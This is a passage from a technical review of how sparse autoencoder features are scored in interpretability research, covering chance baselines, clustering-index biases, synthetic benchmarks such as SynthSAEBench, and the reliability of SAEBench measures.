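The probability is 0.904 for no hits, 0.092 for one, 0.0038 for two and 0.00008 for three. A single random feature therefore has an average F1 of only 0.01. But the chance that the best of m independent features has at least n hits is

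1 − (1 − P(n or more hits))^m

For two or more hits, this is 32% with 100 features and 98% with 1,000. The table shows how likely each best F1 is:

| Random features searched | Best F1 is 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 31% | 1% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 43% | 56% | 1% |

The typical best F1 is 0.1 among 100 features, 0.2 among 1,000 and 0.3 among 10,000. Growth then slows, and a 50% chance of reaching 0.4 would take about 670,000 features. Still, averaged over many such concepts, the best F1 would rise from 0.13 with 100 features to 0.26 with 10,000, so a large dictionary can score higher than a small one without having learned anything.

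Combining features further raises the best score expected by chance. If the best of 10,000 random features scores 0.3, a search that can add two more features to it will typically reach about 0.35.

More data greatly lowers the scores that features can reach by luck. With 10,000 texts, a concept labeled on 100 of them, and 10,000 random features that each fire on 100, the best feature typically has an F1 of only 0.06. Luck is therefore mainly a problem for concepts with few positive examples. In the running example, feature C has an F1 of 0.67 for "legal", which is labeled on 50 texts. The best of 10,000 random features firing on 25 texts each would typically get 0.19, so C's score is clearly not luck.

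### Four controls

The simplest remedy is to choose the match on one set of inputs and score it on another, as Simon and Zou did with their two halves of the protein data. A random feature that scored 0.3 on the first 1,000 texts would average 0.01 on the next 1,000. However, splitting the data leaves fewer examples of a rare concept in each half.

Another option is to shuffle the labels among the inputs, repeat the whole search, and do this many times. The best scores from the shuffled runs show what the same features would achieve by luck. If the inputs are tokens, it is safer to shuffle whole texts, since neighbouring tokens tend to share both labels and firings.

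A researcher can also replace each feature with a random one that fires equally often. The firing rates have to match because even an uninformative feature gets a higher F1 by firing more often. However, independent random features overstate the best F1 expected by chance when the real features overlap. If 10,000 features were really 100 features with 100 copies each, the typical best F1 by chance would be 0.1, not 0.3. Shuffling the labels avoids this error because it preserves the overlap between features.

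A random direction in the model's activations can correlate with a concept, because the activations already contain information about many concepts. The correlation will hold on new data, and none of the controls above accounts for it. An untrained SAE, which has random weights but receives the same activations, is the control for this.

| Control | What it corrects for | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
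| Separate data for matching and scoring | Matches that don't repeat on new inputs | Real correlations between random directions and concepts |
| Shuffled labels | Dictionary size, firing rates, overlap between features | The same |
| Random features with matched firing rates | Dictionary size and firing rates | The same, and it overcorrects if features overlap |
| Untrained SAE | Dictionary size and information already in the activations | Differences in firing rates between trained and untrained features |

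The first and last controls work well together because the first gives an unbiased score for the chosen feature and the last shows how much of that score is due to training.

### The adjusted matching score

Klotz and colleagues build the last control into their score. They match features to each concept, average the F1 over concepts, and then do the same with an untrained SAE:

adjusted score = mean F1 of the trained SAE − mean F1 of the untrained SAE

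The trained and untrained SAEs must use the same matching rule. The untrained SAE's score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, on both datasets (birds and everyday scenes) and with both image models (CLIP and DINOv2).

The adjustment can reveal that a match is no better than chance. When Klotz and colleagues tried a matching method that uses the size of activations, its adjusted scores on the bird data were close to zero, and the version with one feature per attribute scored below the untrained SAE.

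A weakness of this formula is that it only subtracts the untrained SAE's score, so the highest possible result falls as a larger dictionary raises that score. If the untrained SAE scores 0.30, a perfect trained SAE gets 0.70. ARI and AMI avoid this by also dividing by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score, which can change which SAE ranks higher. Suppose a small SAE scores 0.60 against 0.20 for its untrained version, and a large one scores 0.66 against 0.30. With subtraction alone, the small SAE ranks higher, by 0.40 to 0.36. After dividing these results by 0.80 and 0.70 respectively, the large one ranks higher, by 0.51 to 0.50.

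Klotz and colleagues also tested whether scores can distinguish between trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. They compared the matching score, without the subtraction, with three earlier scores and with their own test on edited images, which checks whether the matched features respond when one attribute changes.

| Score | What it measures | Result without training |
|---|---|---|
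| Matching score | F1 between matched features and labels | Clear drop |
| Edited-image test | Response of matched features to a changed attribute | Drop to nearly zero |
| MonoSemanticity score (MS) | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Hardly moved |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | How well a trained predictor links features to attributes | Hardly moved on birds, but did on everyday scenes |
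| CKNNA | Whether inputs keep the same nearest neighbours | Dropped for random activations, rose for the untrained SAE |

This is good evidence against using MS to rank whole SAEs, although Klotz and colleagues, who averaged the two monosemanticity scores over all features, acknowledge that the scores were not designed for that. The result is weaker evidence against CKNNA. Random projections tend to preserve distances between points, so an untrained SAE may keep neighbours together better than a trained one. CKNNA could therefore be measuring what it should, and it would be a mistake to read it as a score for interpretability.

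### SAEs with frozen random parts

An untrained SAE is an easy opponent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use harder ones, in which part of the SAE stays random and the rest trains normally:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and the encoder learns when to use it.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each feature fires stay random. The SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
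- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these baselines on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens each. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of activations per batch instead of per input. Probe accuracy is how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as a profession or a language, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing the features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

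| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe 200 features from each SAE and use the descriptions to predict which texts activate each feature. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

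Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They attribute part of the probing result to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAE on every metric, so saying that the baselines "match" it is too strong. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls far behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all the models and baselines tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing and all 30 on variance explained. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that there was no difference.

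The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its features have a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have one of 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within the allowed range of any starting direction is below 10^−315, but a feature can be useful without pointing straight at a concept. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the similarity a feature can reach with other directions from 0.6 to about 0.31. It lowered probe accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These drops are small, which supports the argument of Korznikov and colleagues more than the original result does.

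For scores based on firing, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline, because the encoder determines when a feature fires and the other two baselines train it normally. The frozen encoder did worst on probing, but its 0.64 is still well over half of the fully trained SAE's gain over guessing. Random directions can evidently produce a fair part of that gain when there are 73,728 to choose from.

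This fits Klotz and colleagues' finding that matching scores do separate trained from untrained SAEs. Their dictionaries had at most 4,096 features, and no part of their untrained SAE had learned anything. A matching score that separates those SAEs could still fail to separate a fully trained SAE from a half-random one with a large dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as any new SAE, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap for each metric instead of a single pass-or-fail result. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

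### Comparing several groupings with one set of labels

Having more groups raises clustering scores by chance, just as having a larger dictionary raises matching scores. Dividing the 150 labeled texts at random into five equal groups gives an average NMI of about 0.03. The average rises to 0.22 with 50 groups of three texts, and NMI is 0.42 with one group per text. An SAE that spreads its inputs over more features therefore gets a higher NMI without matching the concepts any better.

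AMI corrects the average to zero in each case, but it doesn't correct the spread. On the 150 texts, the standard deviation of AMI is about 0.008 for two equal random groups and about 0.014 for ten. If a researcher scores many groupings against the same labels and keeps the best, those with a wider spread will be chosen more often by luck. Romano and colleagues report that this favours groupings with many clusters.

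Their remedy is the standardized mutual information (SMI), which divides by the standard deviation:

SMI = (MI − E[MI]) / √Var(MI)

Klede and colleagues recommend SMI when comparing more than three groupings with fewer than five inputs per combination of group and label. Interpretability data can easily fall below that limit. With 1,000 features and 34 labels, meeting it would take 170,000 inputs. Shani and colleagues' test of word categories had only 0.9 words per combination, but all their models had the same number of clusters, which should remove most of the bias. SMI is even slower to compute exactly than AMI, but Klede and colleagues' sampling method works for both.

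### What counts as a random grouping

Every correction for chance depends on what "random" means. ARI and AMI shuffle the inputs while keeping the size of every group fixed. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, consider two alternatives, which draw either from all groupings with the same number of groups, whatever their sizes, or from all possible groupings. They also argue that when one side is a fixed set of labels, only the other side should be random. This changes the correction under the two alternatives but not under shuffling.

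For the Rand index, all three cases follow one formula. Let s be the chance that two inputs share a group in a random grouping, and t the share of pairs that have the same label. Then

expected Rand index = s·t + (1 − s)(1 − t)

In the running example t is 0.27 and the Rand index is 0.87. The three meanings of "random" give these results:

| Random groupings | s | Expected Rand index | Adjusted Rand index |
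|---|---|---|---|
| Same group sizes | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Same number of groups | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| All groupings | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The last row differs most because a typical random grouping of 150 texts has about 40 small groups, so most pairs of texts fall in different groups and agree with the labels by default.

The choice can also change the order of results. Gates and Ahn compared four groupings of 20 items. The most similar pair stayed the same under every version of the Rand index, but the order of the other five pairs varied. They also ran the k-means clustering algorithm 400 times on 1,797 handwritten digits. It always produced ten groups, but their sizes differed in almost every run. Correcting for chance with only the number of groups fixed changed the order of the ten best runs.

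Whether a method beats chance can even depend on how chance is defined. Gates and Ahn clustered tissue samples from 35 cancer studies by gene activity. In seven studies, the result was better than chance when the random clusterings had fixed group sizes, but worse than chance when only the number of groups was fixed. In three others, the reverse was true.

Gates and Ahn advise keeping fixed whatever the clustering method keeps fixed. For clusters of BERT activations, that is the number of clusters. Assigning each input to its most active SAE feature fixes neither the number of groups nor their sizes, so the advice doesn't determine what to keep fixed there. Keeping the sizes fixed seems better for SAEs. When there are many more inputs than groups, drawing from all groupings with a given number of groups produces groups of nearly equal size, but SAE features differ enormously in how often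 they fire. Gates and Ahn also suggest that a random model with a few large groups and many small ones might be more realistic for some data.

Romano and colleagues advise choosing between ARI and AMI based on how balanced the groups are. That is a separate decision about which index to correct, and the standard versions of both assume fixed group sizes.

### Two biases in NMI

*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) traces NMI's problems to two sources. It treats mutual information as the saving in communication when one person sends the labels of all inputs to another who already knows the grouping. The sender can first send a table of how many inputs have each combination of group and label, and then just enough information to pick out the right labels among those that fit the table. Mutual information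 measures how much shorter this message is than sending the labels from scratch.

The usual formula leaves out the bits needed to send the table. This number is small with a few large groups but can be huge with many small ones. If every input has its own group, the table already contains all the labels, so the true saving is zero, but the usual formula gives the maximum saving.

The other bias comes from dividing by the average entropy of the labels and the grouping. This average depends on the grouping being tested, so dividing by it can reverse the ranking of two groupings. For example, 27 inputs might be divided equally among three labels, with each label split evenly into three groups. The groups determine the labels completely, but NMI is only 0.67 because the grouping has twice the entropy of the labels.

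Jerdee and colleagues correct both problems. They include the cost of the table, which gives the reduced mutual information I(grouping; labels), and divide by its value for a perfect grouping:

corrected score = I(grouping; labels) / I(labels; labels)

Both changes are necessary. Dividing ordinary mutual information by the entropy of the labels gives homogeneity, which is a perfect 1.00 when each text has its own feature. The usual divisor partly offsets the bias towards many groups, so replacing it without also correcting for chance makes that bias worse.

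To see whether this matters in practice, Jerdee and colleagues tested community-detection algorithms on artificial networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes with known communities. They scored the algorithms by ordinary, adjusted and reduced mutual information, each with both kinds of divisor. The InfoMap algorithm did best under all six measures when the communities were distinct and the network was fairly large.

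Elsewhere, the best-scoring method depended on the measure. The main contenders were two versions of modularity maximization, which looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. One used the standard setting and the other a setting that favours small communities. The small-community version usually scored higher on ordinary NMI, while the standard version usually scored higher on the corrected measure. On networks of 3,200 nodes, the small-community version found far too many communities over much of the range.

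The clearest evidence against NMI comes from networks whose communities were too faint for any algorithm to find. Most of the other measures correctly gave negative scores there, but NMI still gave high scores to the algorithm that produced many small groups. In the remaining cases, which algorithm is best depends partly on how bad it is to split a community, so the corrected score's results can't prove that it is right.

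AMI gave results fairly similar to the corrected score's, although it indicated somewhat more structure in the faintest networks. Jerdee and colleagues prefer their own measure because AMI's average gives most weight to tables in which every group has nearly the same mix of labels, which is rare in real tables. For SAE work, replacing NMI with AMI probably brings most of the benefit of the corrected score.

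## How scores rank sparse autoencoders when the true features are known

When an SAE feature scores badly against a labeled concept in a real model, the cause is often unclear. The SAE may have missed the concept, the labels may be wrong or too coarse, or the model may not represent the concept as one direction. The last possibility remains even with exact labels, such as those for chess and Othello boards. With synthetic data, researchers choose the true features, generate activations from them, and check which ones an SAE finds. They can also test whether the scores used on real models rank SAEs correctly.

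Results from toy models may not generalise, but using realistic tasks requires detailed knowledge of how a model solves them. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe this trade-off in *SAGE*. Their method estimates a real model's features from labeled attributes of a task, so its ground truth is only approximate.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be larger and more realistic than earlier toy models, many of which had fewer than ten features. Its 16,384 true features are random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. So many directions can't all be perpendicular, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. Each activation vector comes from four steps:

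1. Decide which features fire, with slight correlations between them. The most common has a firing probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
2. Apply the hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a feature can have four children. A child fires only if its parent does, and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time, as when a text about an animal is about either a dog or a cat.
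3. Draw a strength for each firing feature from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5, replacing negative values with zero. A child's strength also rises with its parent's.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant vector.

On average 34 features fire at once, about 25 of them from the 4,096 most common. The recommended SAEs also have 4,096 features.

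The benchmark computes MCC by pairing decoder directions with true directions through Hungarian matching. A random direction would score about 0.15. For F1, the benchmark compares each SAE feature with the true feature whose direction is closest, and counts any activation above zero as firing. Because the match depends on direction and the score depends on firing, searching 16,384 candidates doesn't inflate F1 by chance.

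### Which SAEs come out best

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE. Two are the Matryoshka and BatchTopK types, and a third is the standard type with the sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before choosing the next. These are the results Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give for two levels of L0, averaged over training runs:

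| SAE | F1, L0 25 | MCC, L0 25 | Variance explained, L0 25 | F1, L0 20 | MCC, L0 20 | Variance explained, L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.746 | 0.770 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.789 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Standard | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 0.827 |

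At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka SAEs have the highest F1 and MCC, but they explain less variance than every other type except standard SAEs. Matching-pursuit SAEs explain the most variance but have the lowest F1 and the second-lowest MCC. Choosing the SAE that best reconstructs activations would therefore select one of the worst at finding the true features.

The order also depends on the score and on L0. Matching-pursuit SAEs rank last on F1, and standard SAEs rank last on MCC. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK overtakes Matryoshka on MCC, and Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on F1 shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's decline at low L0 to features that almost never fire, rather than to a basic flaw in the design. These differences are much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which is at most 0.005 for every score in the table.

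To find out why matching pursuit does so badly, they varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of true features the same. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between directions. More overlap lowered the variance explained by the other SAEs, but raised it for matching pursuit while lowering its MCC and F1. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps by using a feature when its direction happens to reduce the error, even if the matching concept is absent.

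The most surprising change in the ranking came when they raised the standard deviation of firing strengths from 0.5 to 10. At the high end, standard SAEs had the best MCC of all five types, for reasons they don't know. MCC rose for every type of SAE while F1 fell. Their explanation is that strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find, whereas weak firings are hard to tell from the overlap of other features.

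The data itself may also cause part of the fall in F1. With a mean of about 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, roughly a third of strengths would be negative and become zero. These cases still count as firings by the paper's definition, but they add nothing to the activation, so no SAE could detect them.

### Why F1 falls with L0 while MCC stays high

Raising L0 makes an SAE's features fire more often, which catches more true cases but adds false alarms. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the SAE's 4,096 features track the 4,096 most common true ones, of which about 25 fire on each input. If the counts are added up over all features, L0 alone sets these upper limits:

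| L0 | Highest precision | Highest recall | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 45 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The benchmark averages F1 over features instead, so the limits are only a guide. Matryoshka SAEs fit them well, with F1 peaking at an L0 of about 25 to 30. For the other types, F1 mostly falls as L0 rises from 15 to 45. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better results at an L0 of 20 to absorption. If general features don't fire on inputs where specific ones do, fewer than 25 firings are correct, and the rest are false positives in an SAE held to an L0 of 25.

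MCC behaves differently because it measures only direction. Suppose feature B fires with an activation of 1 on the 40 dog texts and 0.05 on 40 texts about other things. Its precision drops to 0.50 and its F1 to 0.67, but its direction barely changes, because during training each input changes a feature's direction in proportion to the feature's activation. A feature can therefore have a high MCC and still be a poor detector.

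A feature can also fire at the right times but point in a slightly wrong direction. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) trained a decoder with 4,096 features on the true firings, and its MCC was about 0.87. This is probably because the decoder has to rebuild activations containing 16,384 features, so its directions absorb parts of the features it lacks. Matryoshka's 0.79 is therefore closer to the best achievable score than its distance from 1 suggests, at least for SAEs trained to minimise reconstruction error.

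### The gap to supervised probes

No SAE in the original comparison had an F1 above about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a linear probe on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Their AUROC was 0.9999 and their accuracy 0.9998, which again shows how poorly those two scores distinguish between good detectors of rare features.

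They take the gap as evidence of a real limitation in current SAEs, since the synthetic features are the kind SAEs are meant to find. But the comparison favours the probes, because each probe's threshold was tuned to maximise F1 while the threshold for SAE features was fixed at zero. Tuning the SAE features' thresholds too would show how much of the gap comes from badly placed thresholds and how much from features that mix concepts.

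The gap has since closed on this benchmark. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, repeatedly modified a Matryoshka SAE and kept the changes that helped. These changes raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Another researcher then reported an F1 of 0.989, higher than that of the probes, using a method that switches off any active feature whose removal would barely worsen reconstruction.

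These results show that SAEs can detect the synthetic features very well. They are weak evidence of better SAEs in general, because Claude optimised the benchmark score directly. Chanin suspects that many of the gains are specific to this one synthetic model, and early tests on language models gave mixed results.

### Do the usual scores follow the truth?

Researchers can't calculate the true MCC or F1 of an SAE trained on a real model, so they use indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked three scores from SAEBench on 35 SAEs trained on the synthetic data, covering the same five types at seven levels of L0. (The audit also tests these scores on real models.)

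- **Sparse probing** picks the k SAE features most informative about a concept, trains a simple classifier on them and measures its accuracy.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of several related concepts. It then removes the N SAE features that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more this hurts that probe than the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a probe on data where a wanted and an unwanted concept always occur together. It then removes the N SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the confusion comes back.

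Chanin built synthetic versions of all three, with 92 probing tasks, 60 groups of four sibling features for TPP, and 9 to 12 pairs of concepts for SCR. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the truth. A value of 1 means the score puts the 35 SAEs in the correct order, and −1 means it reverses that order. If a score were unrelated to the truth, its correlation would typically fall within about 0.17 of zero.

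| Score | With true MCC | With true F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

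All these rows use concepts made from the 4,096 most common features. Combinations, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 both fire", are included because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature.

Chanin counts a score as valid if it correlates with either MCC or F1, because they measure different aspects of quality. This is lenient, since MCC and F1 often disagree. TPP with N = 500 would count as valid because its correlation with MCC is +0.60, although its correlation with F1 is −0.49. In a control test with concepts too rare for the SAEs to have learned, TPP's correlation with MCC was even higher, at +0.71, so TPP seems to measure something other than how well an SAE isolates the concepts being tested.

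### Why sparse probing follows MCC more closely than F1

Sparse probing and MCC agree across normally trained SAEs because neither score falls much when features fire too often. The agreement seems odd given that probing uses only the features' activations and MCC uses only their directions. Replacing the decoder's directions with random ones would ruin the MCC score without changing the probing score.

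Chanin's explanation is that the classifier can learn its own threshold and ignore weak, mistaken firings. F1 at a threshold of zero counts them all. The balanced test sets probably contribute too. A feature with a recall of 0.95 that also fires on 2% of the inputs without its concept has an accuracy of 0.965 on a balanced test set. But the 4,096 most common true features fire on about 0.6% of inputs on average, and when its concept is that rare, the same feature has a precision of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36.

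Sparse probing also distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. With k = 16 and single features, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Harder concepts help, and the correlation for combinations of features was +0.87.

### How a perfect SAE lost to eleven trained ones

Chanin also built a perfect SAE. Its decoder directions are the 4,096 most common true features, and its activations are the true activations of those features, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. SCR with N = 10, the usual setting, still ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

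The correlation may turn negative because SCR removes a fixed number of features. If the unwanted concept is a single true feature, the perfect SAE stores it in one feature, and at most three ancestors in the tree always fire with it. SCR removes ten features anyway, and the other six or more may carry information that the probe needs. With N = 500, SCR removes an eighth of the dictionary. The extra removals could do the most damage to SAEs that keep each concept in its own feature.

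SCR is also sensitive to details unrelated to the SAE. In one test that included deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect one, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.79 when the probe trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64.

Chanin repeated the analysis on three variants of the synthetic model. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin considers too wide a range to be noise. But noise is harder to rule out with only five trained SAEs per variant, because the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The perfect SAE's low ranking is stronger evidence against SCR.

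### Good reconstruction with almost no true features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler synthetic test before testing their half-random SAEs. They generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 firing at a time on average. To favor the SAEs, they matched them to the data, with exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

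When all true features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9%, which the researchers attribute to TopK's stricter limit on how many features can fire on each input. This test is hard because the features are crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature and its closest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

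In a second version, firing rates varied from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

An SAE that finds only 7 to 9% of the features can still explain much of the variance if those features are the most common ones. Given how the firing rates were drawn, the most common 7% of features account for about half of all firings, and the most common 9% for about 59%. The equal-rate version is better evidence that reconstruction is a poor measure of recovery, because no small group of features dominates. The uneven version shows a different problem that matters for monitoring, which is that an SAE can miss a rare feature with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

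Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. They measured the average similarity between true features and their closest SAE features. With k = 20, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka came last, but in the original benchmark it was nearly tied with BatchTopK and JumpReLU on MCC at the same L0. The original comparison didn't include TopK, so TopK's first place doesn't contradict it.

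Two differences probably explain the conflicting results for Matryoshka. If the average covers all 16,384 true features, as in the researchers' simpler test, it penalises every feature an SAE misses, while MCC covers only 4,096 matched pairs. The SAEs scored with the average also seem to have had larger dictionaries, because TopK reached 0.825 with k = 100. With 4,096 SAE features, each would have to represent four true features, and one direction can have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with four nearly perpendicular directions. Matryoshka's lead may therefore hold only for dictionaries much smaller than the number of true features.

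### How far the synthetic results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, so a design that fails when this is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument holds for designs that fail, provided the synthetic data isn't harder than real activations in some other way. This is hard to check, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how much they overlap. The benchmark's level of overlap is what its designers would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but that estimate could be far off.

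A good synthetic result shows much less, because some real features may not be linear directions, and the designers warn of "unknown unknowns" that no one has thought to simulate. They also note that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including Matryoshka's strong scores despite its weaker reconstruction. This is somewhat reassuring, but part of the evidence for the pattern in real models comes from SAEBench, the same set of scores that Chanin found inadequate.

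TopK was by far the best at recovering features in both of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests. But on Gemma-2-2B, the half-random versions of every type, including TopK, stayed competitive with the fully trained ones. The researchers conclude that TopK's advantage in the synthetic tests was probably an artifact of the simplified data.

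## How scores rank features and methods on real models

Studies on real models have found that changing the score sometimes changes which system ranks first and sometimes changes only the gaps between systems, not their order. Only a change in first place affects which SAE or method a researcher should pick.

### Which SAEs lead in SAEBench

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. They scored the SAEs on eight measures. With the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, these types led on six of them:

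| Measure | Leading type |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered (how well the model still predicts text from the rebuilt activations) | BatchTopK below an L0 of 100, with most types about equal from 100 to 500 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka |
| SCR | Matryoshka |
| TPP | Matryoshka |
| Causal editing | Matryoshka |
| Probing with one feature | Matryoshka at an L0 of 40 to 200, but standard SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best overall |

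Matryoshka SAEs don't lead on the other two, which are automated interpretability and unlearning (removing dangerous biology knowledge by suppressing features).

The top-ranked SAE type on reconstruction is not the top-ranked type on the other measures. Below an L0 of 100, Matryoshka SAEs rank only fifth of seven on loss recovered, so a researcher who chose by reconstruction would reject the type that leads on five other measures. The order also changes among lower-ranked types. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, do better on loss recovered than P-anneal SAEs, which change the sparsity penalty gradually during training, but worse on absorption.

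Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR, but all SAE types score within a narrow range on one-feature probing. The paper counts probing as a win for Matryoshka, while Karvonen and colleagues describe its result as only "near best" in an online summary.

The best dictionary size also depends on the measure. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every SAE type. They worsened absorption for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and worsened SCR for most types but not Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting caused the declines. The larger SAEs may also have needed more training, since all the SAEs were trained on the same amount of text.

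A ranking can change for reasons other than the choice of measure. Standard SAEs had low absorption in the first release of SAEBench, but the highest of all after the researchers improved the training method. Karvonen and colleagues think dead features, which never fire, caused the early result. Between the first release and the paper, the researchers also redefined the absorption score to include partial absorption, which may have contributed to the change in ranking.

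Matryoshka's five wins are less reliable than they look. Its advantage on SCR doesn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents the tested concepts weakly. Chanin advises researchers to avoid two measures, SCR and TPP, because of both their results on synthetic data and their behavior on real models.

### How large a difference has to be

Chanin ran the SAEBench evaluations five times on the same SAE, one with 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, and changed only the random seed. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two SAEs that have been evaluated once each is reliable at the 95% level when it exceeds

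2.78 · s · √2 ≈ 3.93s

The number 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for estimating s from only five runs. This gives the following thresholds:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
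| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |

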